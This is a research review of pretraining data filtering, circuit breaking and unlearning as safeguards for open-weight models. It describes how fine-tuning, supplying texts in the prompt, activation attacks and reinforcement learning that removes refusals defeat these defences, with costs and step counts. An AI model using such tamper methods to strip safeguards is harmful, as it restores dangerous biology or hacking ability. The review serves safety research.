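The 2026 conference version adds an experiment on how much data quality matters. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. They compared the results with fine-tuning on the same amount of text, 150 million tokens, from the WMDP papers. The WMDP papers raised scores more in both formats, and the gap was especially large in the cloze format. These results, too, appear only as a graph.

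O'Brien and colleagues take this as evidence that their main attack was strong. It also gives limited support to the idea that an attacker with poor material will do less well. The support is limited because the exam questions came from the WMDP papers, so fine-tuning on those papers would give a model an advantage on this exam even if the other documents taught biology just as well.

The experiment also used only 80,000 of the documents the filter had removed, or about 0.2%. The weak filter took out roughly 35 million documents from the pretraining data and another 4 million from the annealing data. O'Brien and colleagues expect that the gap between the two kinds of data would probably close if an attacker had everything the filter removed. Much of that text was harmless, but the rest came from public sources and is still available to anyone who can find it.

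The experiments do not measure how the effort put into assembling dangerous training data affects how well fine-tuning on it works, although the argument depends on this relationship. Measuring it directly would mean building such a dataset, which few researchers would want to do. Researchers could more safely use the proxy papers, giving attackers different budgets or levels of expertise and comparing the models they produce.

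In the summer of 2025, O'Brien held a version of the view that an attacker who already has the dangerous material gains little from a model that has learned it. He abandoned that view in the autumn of 2026. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who already has virology papers could still benefit from a model that has learned them and can help apply them. If so, having to find the papers first would slow an attacker down, but training a model on them would still be worth the effort.

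O'Brien and colleagues had already distinguished tamper resistance from tamper robustness in 2025, and they did not expect filtering to survive an unlimited amount of high-quality data. They hoped that resistance would be sufficient against people who have little data. That description fits an amateur without scientific training fairly well. Resistance is much less reassuring against a trained biologist, or a group that can pay one, because they can recognise useful papers.

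### Limits of the experiment

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and far less training than commercial models of that size, so the study cannot show how resistance changes as models grow. Later work on medical text suggests that it may weaken. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that larger filtered models need less adversarial fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. In *DETER* (2026), the two largest models caught up after fine-tuning that amounted to well under 0.08% of pretraining, even though the method was meant to be more resistant than filtering.

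The models also had no chat training. A commercial developer would teach a filtered model to follow instructions and reason through problems, and either ability might help it use new material. The scores may therefore understate what an attacker could get from a filtered commercial model.

The exam questions tested proxy knowledge in one field. A model might recover many textbook facts about viral vectors and still lack the practical detail that matters for a weapon, so its scores would make tampering look more dangerous than it is. It could also learn a few crucial procedures while its overall score barely moved. O'Brien and colleagues used the existing test as their target and did not try to define which biological knowledge a model should lack. A developer releasing a real model would have to define that.

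The most important limit of these tests, and of any like them, is that they give only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, though they tuned their attacks to be as strong as they could make them. If one attack fails to recover the knowledge in 10,000 steps, a better one might still do it in 1,000. Earlier safeguards had often looked durable until outsiders attacked them, and here the people who designed the filter also designed the attacks. Partly for this reason, EleutherAI published the models and invited other researchers to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than its own experiments suggest.

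## What filtering did not stop, and what adding a second defence achieved

The fine-tuning attacks were attempts to train the missing biology knowledge back into the models' weights. A user can also supply that knowledge without changing the weights, by pasting a text on the subject into the prompt.

A language model uses the information in its prompt as well as in its weights. Pretraining text is full of passages in which a later sentence depends on an earlier one, so a model that predicts them well has learned to find the relevant part of a passage and restate it. It can learn this skill from text about football or tax law and apply it to virology, so filtering virology out of the training data does not remove the skill. This matters more now that many people use models as agents, which often have search tools that add web pages to the prompt.

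### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues wrote a new test to measure the effect. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the abstracts of 1,000 of the WMDP proxy papers and had it write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts should already know the answer, while non-experts should find the question hard unless they have the abstract, which should make it trivial. The model under test gets only the question in the closed-book form and also gets the abstract in the open-book form. In EleutherAI's article, O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book form to a search tool that always returns the right passage, with nothing misleading around it.

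The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. The article suggests that the remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights. This is more plausible because Claude was asked for PhD-level questions that needed "solid background knowledge" as well as the paper, so some questions were probably not trivial even with the abstract.

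Circuit breaking did much better on this test. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when the answer was in the prompt, as expected of a method that disrupts the processing of a subject whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. The test may overstate this resistance somewhat, because the team probably trained the circuit breakers on the same proxy papers that the abstracts came from. If so, the method might do less well on biology texts from elsewhere.

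The open-book result could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the sensitive biology and connect it to a database of that material only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. This only works if the company controls what goes into the prompt, and the developer of an open-weight model does not have that control.

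### What circuit breaking added to filtering

Because filtering happens before training and circuit breaking after it, a developer can use both. The table shows EleutherAI's percentage scores for models with both defences before any attack, with models that had filtering alone for comparison. Random guessing would again score about 25% on the biology tests.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General ability |
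|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 23.9 | 58.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

Plain circuit breaking removed the nine or ten points above chance that the filtered models still scored on multiple-choice biology questions. When added to the strong filter, it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 43.2% to 39.5%, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, from 55.9% to 48.0%. The version with latent adversarial training lowered the MMLU score by about one point and did not lower the HellaSwag score, but it removed slightly less of the biology score.

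Before any attack, filtering contributed little to the version with latent adversarial training. That version alone lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score to 27.4%, below that of either filtered model given the same treatment. A developer would combine the two methods for how they perform together under attack.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models robust to few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and answers in the prompt and which filtering alone had resisted less well. It also made them more resistant to attacks on their activations, including on multiple-choice questions, where filtering alone had done badly. Against fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the combination "might offer slight improvements". A larger gain would be unlikely, because circuit breaking fails early in fine-tuning and leaves only the protection from filtering.

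### When an attacker fine-tunes the model and supplies the text

The combination stops someone who only supplies a text, because circuit breaking is still in place. It also slows down someone who only fine-tunes, because the model has to learn the subject from the training examples. When O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks, fine-tuning the models and giving them the abstracts, none of the defences withstood it.

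The result weakens the argument that a shortage of training data would hold attackers back. Attackers need a large collection of papers to teach a filtered model a whole subject, but to have it answer a question they need only supply a text that contains the answer. Circuit breaking was supposed to protect against supplied texts, but it had failed even under fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. A defence that covers both routes would need to block the use of supplied material even after fine-tuning, and no defence in the study came close to doing so.

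In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool is likely to give an attacker little help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This is a good reply for the open-book test. Its questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so such a person would hardly need the model.

The test is limited because it measures the task where a model helps least. Someone with several hundred papers still has to reconcile the differences between them and work out why an experiment failed, and a capable model could help with that even if every fact came from the papers.

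The footnote states a view that O'Brien abandoned in 2026. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to prevent a model from learning the dangerous knowledge or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He also thinks finding one will take new science, because scaling up known techniques won't be enough.

A direct test would give three groups of non-experts the same papers on a harmless subject. One group would work with a filtered model, one with an unfiltered model and one with no model. If the group with the filtered model did no better than the group with no model, the footnote would be right. The test could not use the models from the 2025 study, because they don't follow instructions, but it could use a filtered model with chat training.

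A reader of O'Brien's original announcement made the related objection that a clever model might not need the text either. If asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy quickly, it might work out how to build a bomb from general chemistry, and developers could prevent this only by removing the chemistry or weakening the model's reasoning. The objection seems stronger for explosives than for biology, where much of the knowledge comes from experiments and nobody could derive it from first principles. But it becomes more serious as models get better at reasoning, and O'Brien himself expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time.

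### The attempt to teach false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model falsehoods in place of the missing knowledge. They reasoned that this would make the model even harder to retrain than leaving out the facts, since an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as fill the gaps. They had some reason for optimism because Anthropic's alignment team had reported in May 2025 that it could implant false beliefs in a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents.

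The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP proxy papers in two ways. The "weak" version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert. Claude changed numbers, names and advanced vocabulary, sometimes inventing words, but left common knowledge unchanged. In the sample the team wrote to guide Claude, the anthrax bacterium is cone-shaped and forms small orange colonies. The "strong" version kept each paragraph's topic but filled the paragraph with jumbled school biology, describing anthrax as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The team then mixed the false papers into the data for the annealing stage.

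O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that training the filtered models on false papers improved on filtering alone. On the multiple-choice questions, the false papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn during fine-tuning attacks. On the other tests, they were more likely to raise the biology scores than to lower them.

They offer two explanations. Text that sounds like biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better, even though the statements were false. Claude also rewrote each passage separately, so one document might give a bacterium one shape and the next another, which left the models no consistent false account to learn.

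For the weak version, Claude was told to leave anything below college level unchanged, while the blocklist had removed whole documents, including their elementary parts. The false papers may therefore also have restored some true background biology that the filter had taken out. This explains the strong version's results less easily, since Claude was supposed to corrupt those papers much more thoroughly. A better experiment would use many documents written to agree with one consistent set of false claims.

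Even if the method worked, a developer would have another reason to hesitate, because a model trained on plausible errors could mislead a medical student who asks an innocent question. A model that lacks the fact may instead answer "I don't know", or at least give an answer that looks doubtful.

### Two studies in which removing toxic text backfired

Two other groups found in 2025 that removing harmful text from the training data could make a model less safe, which seems to contradict the biology results.

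In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for potential harm, from 0 (harmless) to 5. They then gave all the models chat training that included examples of refusals. After that, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, as an ordinary user might, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

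| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals of requests based on the worst text added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text raised the share by five points. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never trained on unsafe material cannot learn how to respond to it, and conclude that ["Safety is not about censorship"](Maini and colleagues). They had more success with rewriting such material. For example, they turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

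O'Brien and colleagues describe the finding as a weakness to certain prompt-based attacks. Their description omits the mathematics fine-tuning, which makes the result more relevant to open-weight models. The filtered biology models had their best results under harmless fine-tuning, but in this case a filtered model did slightly worse than an unfiltered one.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Without further treatment, the model with 10% toxic text was more toxic, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on a standard set of prompts against 41.4 for the model trained on clean text.

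The order reversed when the researchers steered the models by shifting some of their activations away from toxicity as they generated text. Under strong steering, the model trained with toxic text scored 2.6 and the clean one scored 19.8. An automated search for prompts that bring out harmful answers succeeded in 38.5% of attempts against the steered model trained with toxic text and 46% against the steered clean one.

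Li and colleagues think this happens because, when a model has seen few examples of toxicity, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model forms a more distinct representation that is easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% toxic text than from those of the clean model.

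Strong steering reduced fluency more in the model trained with toxic text than in the clean model, so the toxic-text model's better resistance to attack may come partly from writing worse in general. This doesn't explain the whole benefit, because with medium steering the toxic-text model was slightly more fluent than the strongly steered clean model and still much less toxic (8.2 against 19.8).

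For an open-weight model, the more serious problem is that steering happens while the model runs, so users can turn it off, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. Li and colleagues also found a benefit for preference training, which changes the weights themselves. It lowered the toxicity score to 27.5 for the model whose training data was 10% toxic, but only to 38.9 for the model trained on clean data. The study shows that toxic data can make a model easier to control, but the researchers did not test whether that advantage would survive fine-tuning.

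### Knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge but fails for propensities, or general tendencies. The knowledge they mean is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model cannot state which viral vector works in non-dividing cells unless it has learned that fact, but it needs no particular fact to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request. It can learn rudeness from novels and instruction-following from cookery questions, so a filter cannot remove the sources of these behaviours without also removing ordinary language.

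To test the idea, the team attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Few-shot prompting worked considerably better on the filtered model. Circuit breaking protected both. These results fit the hypothesis, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that the models are small and larger ones may behave differently.

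Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image generator trained only on images that four automatic judges had all rated safe still produced unsafe images in 13.6% of tests. Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe images for every model in the study, whatever its original training data. The biology models had shown no such change after fine-tuning on harmless text. The comparison is loose, however, because the fine-tuning also made the pictures more realistic, which may be why the judges rated more of them unsafe.

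There is also evidence that removing knowledge does not always make refusal training less effective, contrary to what the explanation by Maini and colleagues might suggest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models that knew little medicine learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

Casper and colleagues note that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to produce durable safeguards, but that filtering out a narrower scientific topic does not. This fits the original hypothesis less neatly, because narrow topics are precise knowledge from a small number of documents and should therefore be the easiest case. Perhaps a model can fill a small gap with what it learned from neighbouring subjects. If so, the breadth of the removed material matters, as well as whether that material is knowledge.

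The studies also measured different things. The biology test counted correct answers, while Maini and colleagues counted harmful requests that succeeded. A model trained without biology might agree to help with a biological weapon and then give useless instructions. It would look safe on the biology test but possibly unsafe on Maini and colleagues' measure. The biology models had no chat training, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether they would agree to such requests. Part of the apparent conflict may come from these differences rather than from filtering itself.

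A fairer comparison would train three models of the same size from one pretraining dataset, one on all of it, one with the biology removed and one with the toxic text removed. Researchers would give all three the same chat training, attack them in the same ways, and record separately whether each model tried to help and whether its answers were correct. It would count against the hypothesis if filtering out toxic text made a model reluctant to write it even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, or if the model trained without biology recovered that knowledge as quickly as a model with circuit breaking.

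Before running such a test, researchers would have to decide which behaviours are knowledge and which are tendencies. Hacking, for instance, depends on both precise facts about particular software and general programming skill. If they classified it only after seeing whether filtering had worked, they could make either result fit the hypothesis.

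## Whether the filtering result holds for other models, subjects and methods

The 2025 experiment covered one subject and one size of model. Other groups have also filtered training data, and most found that filtering lowers a model's ability in the subject removed from the data. Their results differ on how much ability filtering removes and how much longer its effect lasts than that of unlearning.

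### How much knowledge other filters removed

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published a broader experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and the other only on documents that a classifier had rated harmless. On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Scores for general exam questions, code and prose did not fall significantly.

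This is a small effect on a model that already knew little about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed about half of the advantage in multiple choice and nearly all of it in the cloze format. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, so their result is evidence that filtering is selective, but not that it is durable.

Their comparison of classifiers may be more useful to a developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the unwanted content, scored best on their test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored almost as well. When they added Sonnet as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because the test documents, written by a language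 model, were too unlike real web pages. If so, a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

OpenAI applied GPT-4o's weapons filters to the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, they found that the models had similar biology scores and concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

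Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering. However, the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data, which still leaves a great many biology papers in the training set. The two models probably differed in other ways too. The result is a good reason to doubt that reducing the data on a subject achieves much, but only weak evidence against removing that data entirely.

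### What OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss measured

The comparison was part of a larger test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability.

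OpenAI then trained gpt-oss on biology questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find, and let it use a web browser throughout. The trained model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

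Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the weapons filters had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have improved its scores further. OpenAI's test therefore can't show how durable the filtering was.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

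A web page about farming may contain one sentence on vaccines. A document filter has to delete the whole page or keep the sentence, and stray sentences can add up: GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford compared three ways of filtering:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text, but training ignores the model's predictions of them.
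- Token removal also ignores those predictions, and replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

They measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, document filtering had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, while token removal was equivalent to a cut of over 7,000 times. Token filtering also reduced ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability.

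The earlier finding that models without medical knowledge learn to refuse medical questions more reliably also relied on token removal. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The finding is therefore less encouraging for developers who filter documents, as EleutherAI did.

To compare filtering with unlearning, Rathi and Radford used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), one of the stronger unlearning methods. Like circuit breaking, it changes a finished model's activations. With h and h′ again standing for the original and new activations at some layer, u for a fixed random direction and c for a constant, training makes two quantities small:

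- On text about the unwanted subject, ‖h′ − c·u‖², the squared distance between the new activations and a meaningless random vector.
- On other text, ‖h′ − h‖², the squared distance between the new activations and the old ones.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate achieved this fastest for that model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

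### Why the advantage was 1.5 in one study and over ten in the other

EleutherAI used document filtering, so its tenfold advantage is best compared with Rathi and Radford's figure of 1.5 for that method. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Rathi and Radford measured when each model caught up with the unfiltered one, while the tenfold figure compares the length of an unfinished attack with the points at which safeguards had failed in earlier papers.

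The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can improve at this by learning the papers' style, such as their headings, abbreviations and stock phrases, before it has learned much medicine. In *DETER*, which used the same measure, a document-filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text. That is about the length of a short novel, which can cover only a tiny part of medicine. If every model gets this quick gain from style, the measure makes safeguards look more alike than they are.

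The 2025 filter was also deliberately strict, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missing medical text against removing other text by mistake, so their filter probably left in more of its target subject. Medicine is also a broader subject than the biology in WMDP, and the 2025 models were nearly four times as large. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Both studies found that filtering outlasts unlearning, but the tenfold figure can't be assumed to hold for other filters or subjects.

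### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering only withholds text about an unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of EPFL, a Swiss university, tested whether a model becomes harder to retrain if it is also trained against that subject during pretraining. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the correct next token less probable, the reverse of ordinary training.

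The researchers first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on a selection of the removed documents. They kept separate running averages of past updates for the two kinds of step. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, suppression looked stronger at first, but the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning and the model became much worse at biology.

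The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting medical papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
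| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20. Its advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. General ability hardly declined, but biology declined somewhat more than under document filtering alone. Token removal again did better than document filtering, but only by a factor of about two at the largest size, compared with the factor of almost nine implied by Rathi and Radford's figures. The document filter in *DETER* removed a fifth of all tokens, which may have left less for token removal to improve on.

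The evidence for the twentyfold gain is limited. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they used a gentler suppression setting for the largest one, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. On medical exam questions, token removal matched suppression by the end of a longer attack on the two largest models. Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack needs little data or compute. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and fine-tuning on them would take a single H100 less than a minute by a rough estimate.

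### Filters on models of genomes and proteins

Some open-weight models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this filtering withstood fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

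The researchers fine-tuned the model on several related virus species and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100, it predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in pretraining. Recovery was much harder across larger evolutionary distances. When they held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps improved the model's predictions by only about a fifth in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

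Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning for 28.9 GPU-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. They got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning, by fitting a linear formula to the original model's activations using 5,600 measured mutations. Filtering had therefore left useful information about viruses in the model, though little of it showed in the model's ordinary output. A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, and the researchers do not consider the model readily exploitable.

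Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering fails for niche science topics. That description doesn't fit very well, because the viruses of all animals, plants and fungi are a broad topic. Filtering more likely failed because the remaining data were closely related to what the developers removed. Viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, and some of their genes resemble their hosts' genes.

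Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure the filter's initial effect. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later made this comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Seven of the twelve authors work at AISI, which makes this the institute's most direct follow-up to the 2025 experiment.

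At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for other proteins. The drop was largest for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and close to zero for the family that includes influenza (0.018, from nine sets of measurements). Influenza is an obvious biosecurity concern, so the average overstates how useful this filter is.

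Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. An attacker could easily find the data, since the proteins came from a public database. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering was moderately effective but did not withstand modest fine-tuning.

They also estimate that undoing the 2025 language-model filter would cost less than $100. This is below the $240 calculated earlier because they assume a lower hourly price and take the reported 17 hours on two GPUs to cover all four attacks. Both figures cover the cost of the attack but not of a full recovery.

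### What happens as models grow

Filtering removes more capability from larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues for viral proteins. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but just as much for other proteins. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern at seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialist facts that require text on the subject.

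It is less clear whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Roland and colleagues found that resistance grew with size, but they retrained every model on the same half a million tokens, although the larger models had been pretrained on far more data. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

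This disagreement comes partly from how the researchers trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning became a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Their compute figures also imply that a 650-million-parameter model needed about 1.1 billion tokens to recover and a 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, so the increase may have levelled off.

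An attacker would care more about the total cost of training than about that cost as a share of the developer's. Training on each token costs more in a larger model, so the attacker's cost rises with model size even if the number of tokens stays the same. But the developer's costs usually rise faster, because larger models are also pretrained on more text.

None of these filtering experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They also found that even slightly less accurate labels made filtering noticeably weaker. A stricter threshold could make up for this, but it would somewhat weaken the model's other abilities.

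### Cyber security, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute named cyber-offence alongside biological threats as a subject that developers could filter out. But fixing a security flaw usually requires understanding how an attacker would exploit it. A model that had never read about common flaws might write code full of them and miss them in other people's programs. Filtering out hacking could therefore make the model worse for anyone who writes software, while filtering out virology mainly affects virologists. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

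Roland and colleagues filtered out material on cyber security, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across these subjects, filtering made the models worse at predicting the missing material and hardly affected their predictions of other material. But the cyber security data consisted of academic papers, and the researchers did not test whether the models could find or exploit a flaw. Ordinary computer code stayed in the training data, so a model could lose the vocabulary of security research and still be good at spotting bugs.

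Removing texts about security from the training data may not prevent a model from hacking, because hacking may depend mostly on general skills. OpenAI's tests give some support for this. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model's score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles barely improved. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. This inference rests on one model tested in 2025, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then.

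A company that hosts its own models can also give different users different versions. Training a separate filtered model for each group would be very expensive, so Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM adds a small group of neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text concerns cyber security, the cyber security neurons always learn from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. The company can later switch those neurons off for most customers and leave them on for a security firm.

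In their tests, switching a group off worked about as well as filtering, and the resulting models resisted fine-tuning about equally well. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. On a scale where an unfiltered model scores 1, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, and the GRAM models scored 0.60.

The developer of an open-weight model could delete the cyber security neurons before publishing the weights. But everyone would then get the same version, so defenders would lose the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Researchers could check this for cyber security by training two coding models, one with texts about security and one without, and comparing how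 well each repairs and exploits flaws.

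## How AISI rates the available safeguards, and the research problems its staff set out

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed eleven methods for managing the risks of open-weight models, including filtering. It divided them into safeguards inside the model, tools that developers can release with it, and procedures for developers to follow. AISI rated the methods in a table and described the ratings as the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team. It considered training-data curation and full-access audits two of the most important methods, but said future research could change this judgement.

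### What each method can do once the weights are public

Only safeguards inside the model are present in every copy. One is training-data curation, which means controlling what a model learns from, usually by filtering. AISI's main evidence for curation was the experiment with EleutherAI and Oxford, published the same month. Tamper-resistant fine-tuning would be more convenient, because a developer could apply it to a finished model, but AISI thought current versions were too easy to undo.

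This group also includes model provenance, which means identifying a model and tracing the earlier model it came from. A developer can hide a pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights. Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one derives from the other. Neither technique prevents misuse, but both could help show which released model someone altered to make a harmful one. AISI compares them to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints.

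AISI now seems to have been optimistic in expecting that the main obstacle would be getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these techniques. Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as compressing a model so that it runs on a smaller computer, can make watermarks undetectable. They also estimate that tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would mean comparing millions of pairs of models.

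Anyone running an open-weight model can switch off the tools that come with it, including content filters, monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations, and hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made. Many people presumably never remove the marks, so researchers can still use them to study how far AI-generated material has spread.

AISI lists six procedures, and most of them have to happen before the weights are public:

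- In a staged deployment, a developer gives access to a few users first, watches what they do, and widens access gradually. It loses this control at the last stage, when it publishes the weights.
- Customer checks help a developer decide whom to admit during the earlier stages.
- A full-access audit measures what the model could do after someone has modified it.
- Detailed documentation helps outside researchers study the model and its effects.
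- A developer who discovers a fault can stop offering downloads, which slows the model's spread, and publish a safer replacement. This should work on ordinary users, who tend to want the newest version, but someone who values the fault has no reason to switch.
- The developer can decide not to publish the weights of a dangerous model at all. AISI calls this a strong defence, but it also gives up the benefits of an open release.

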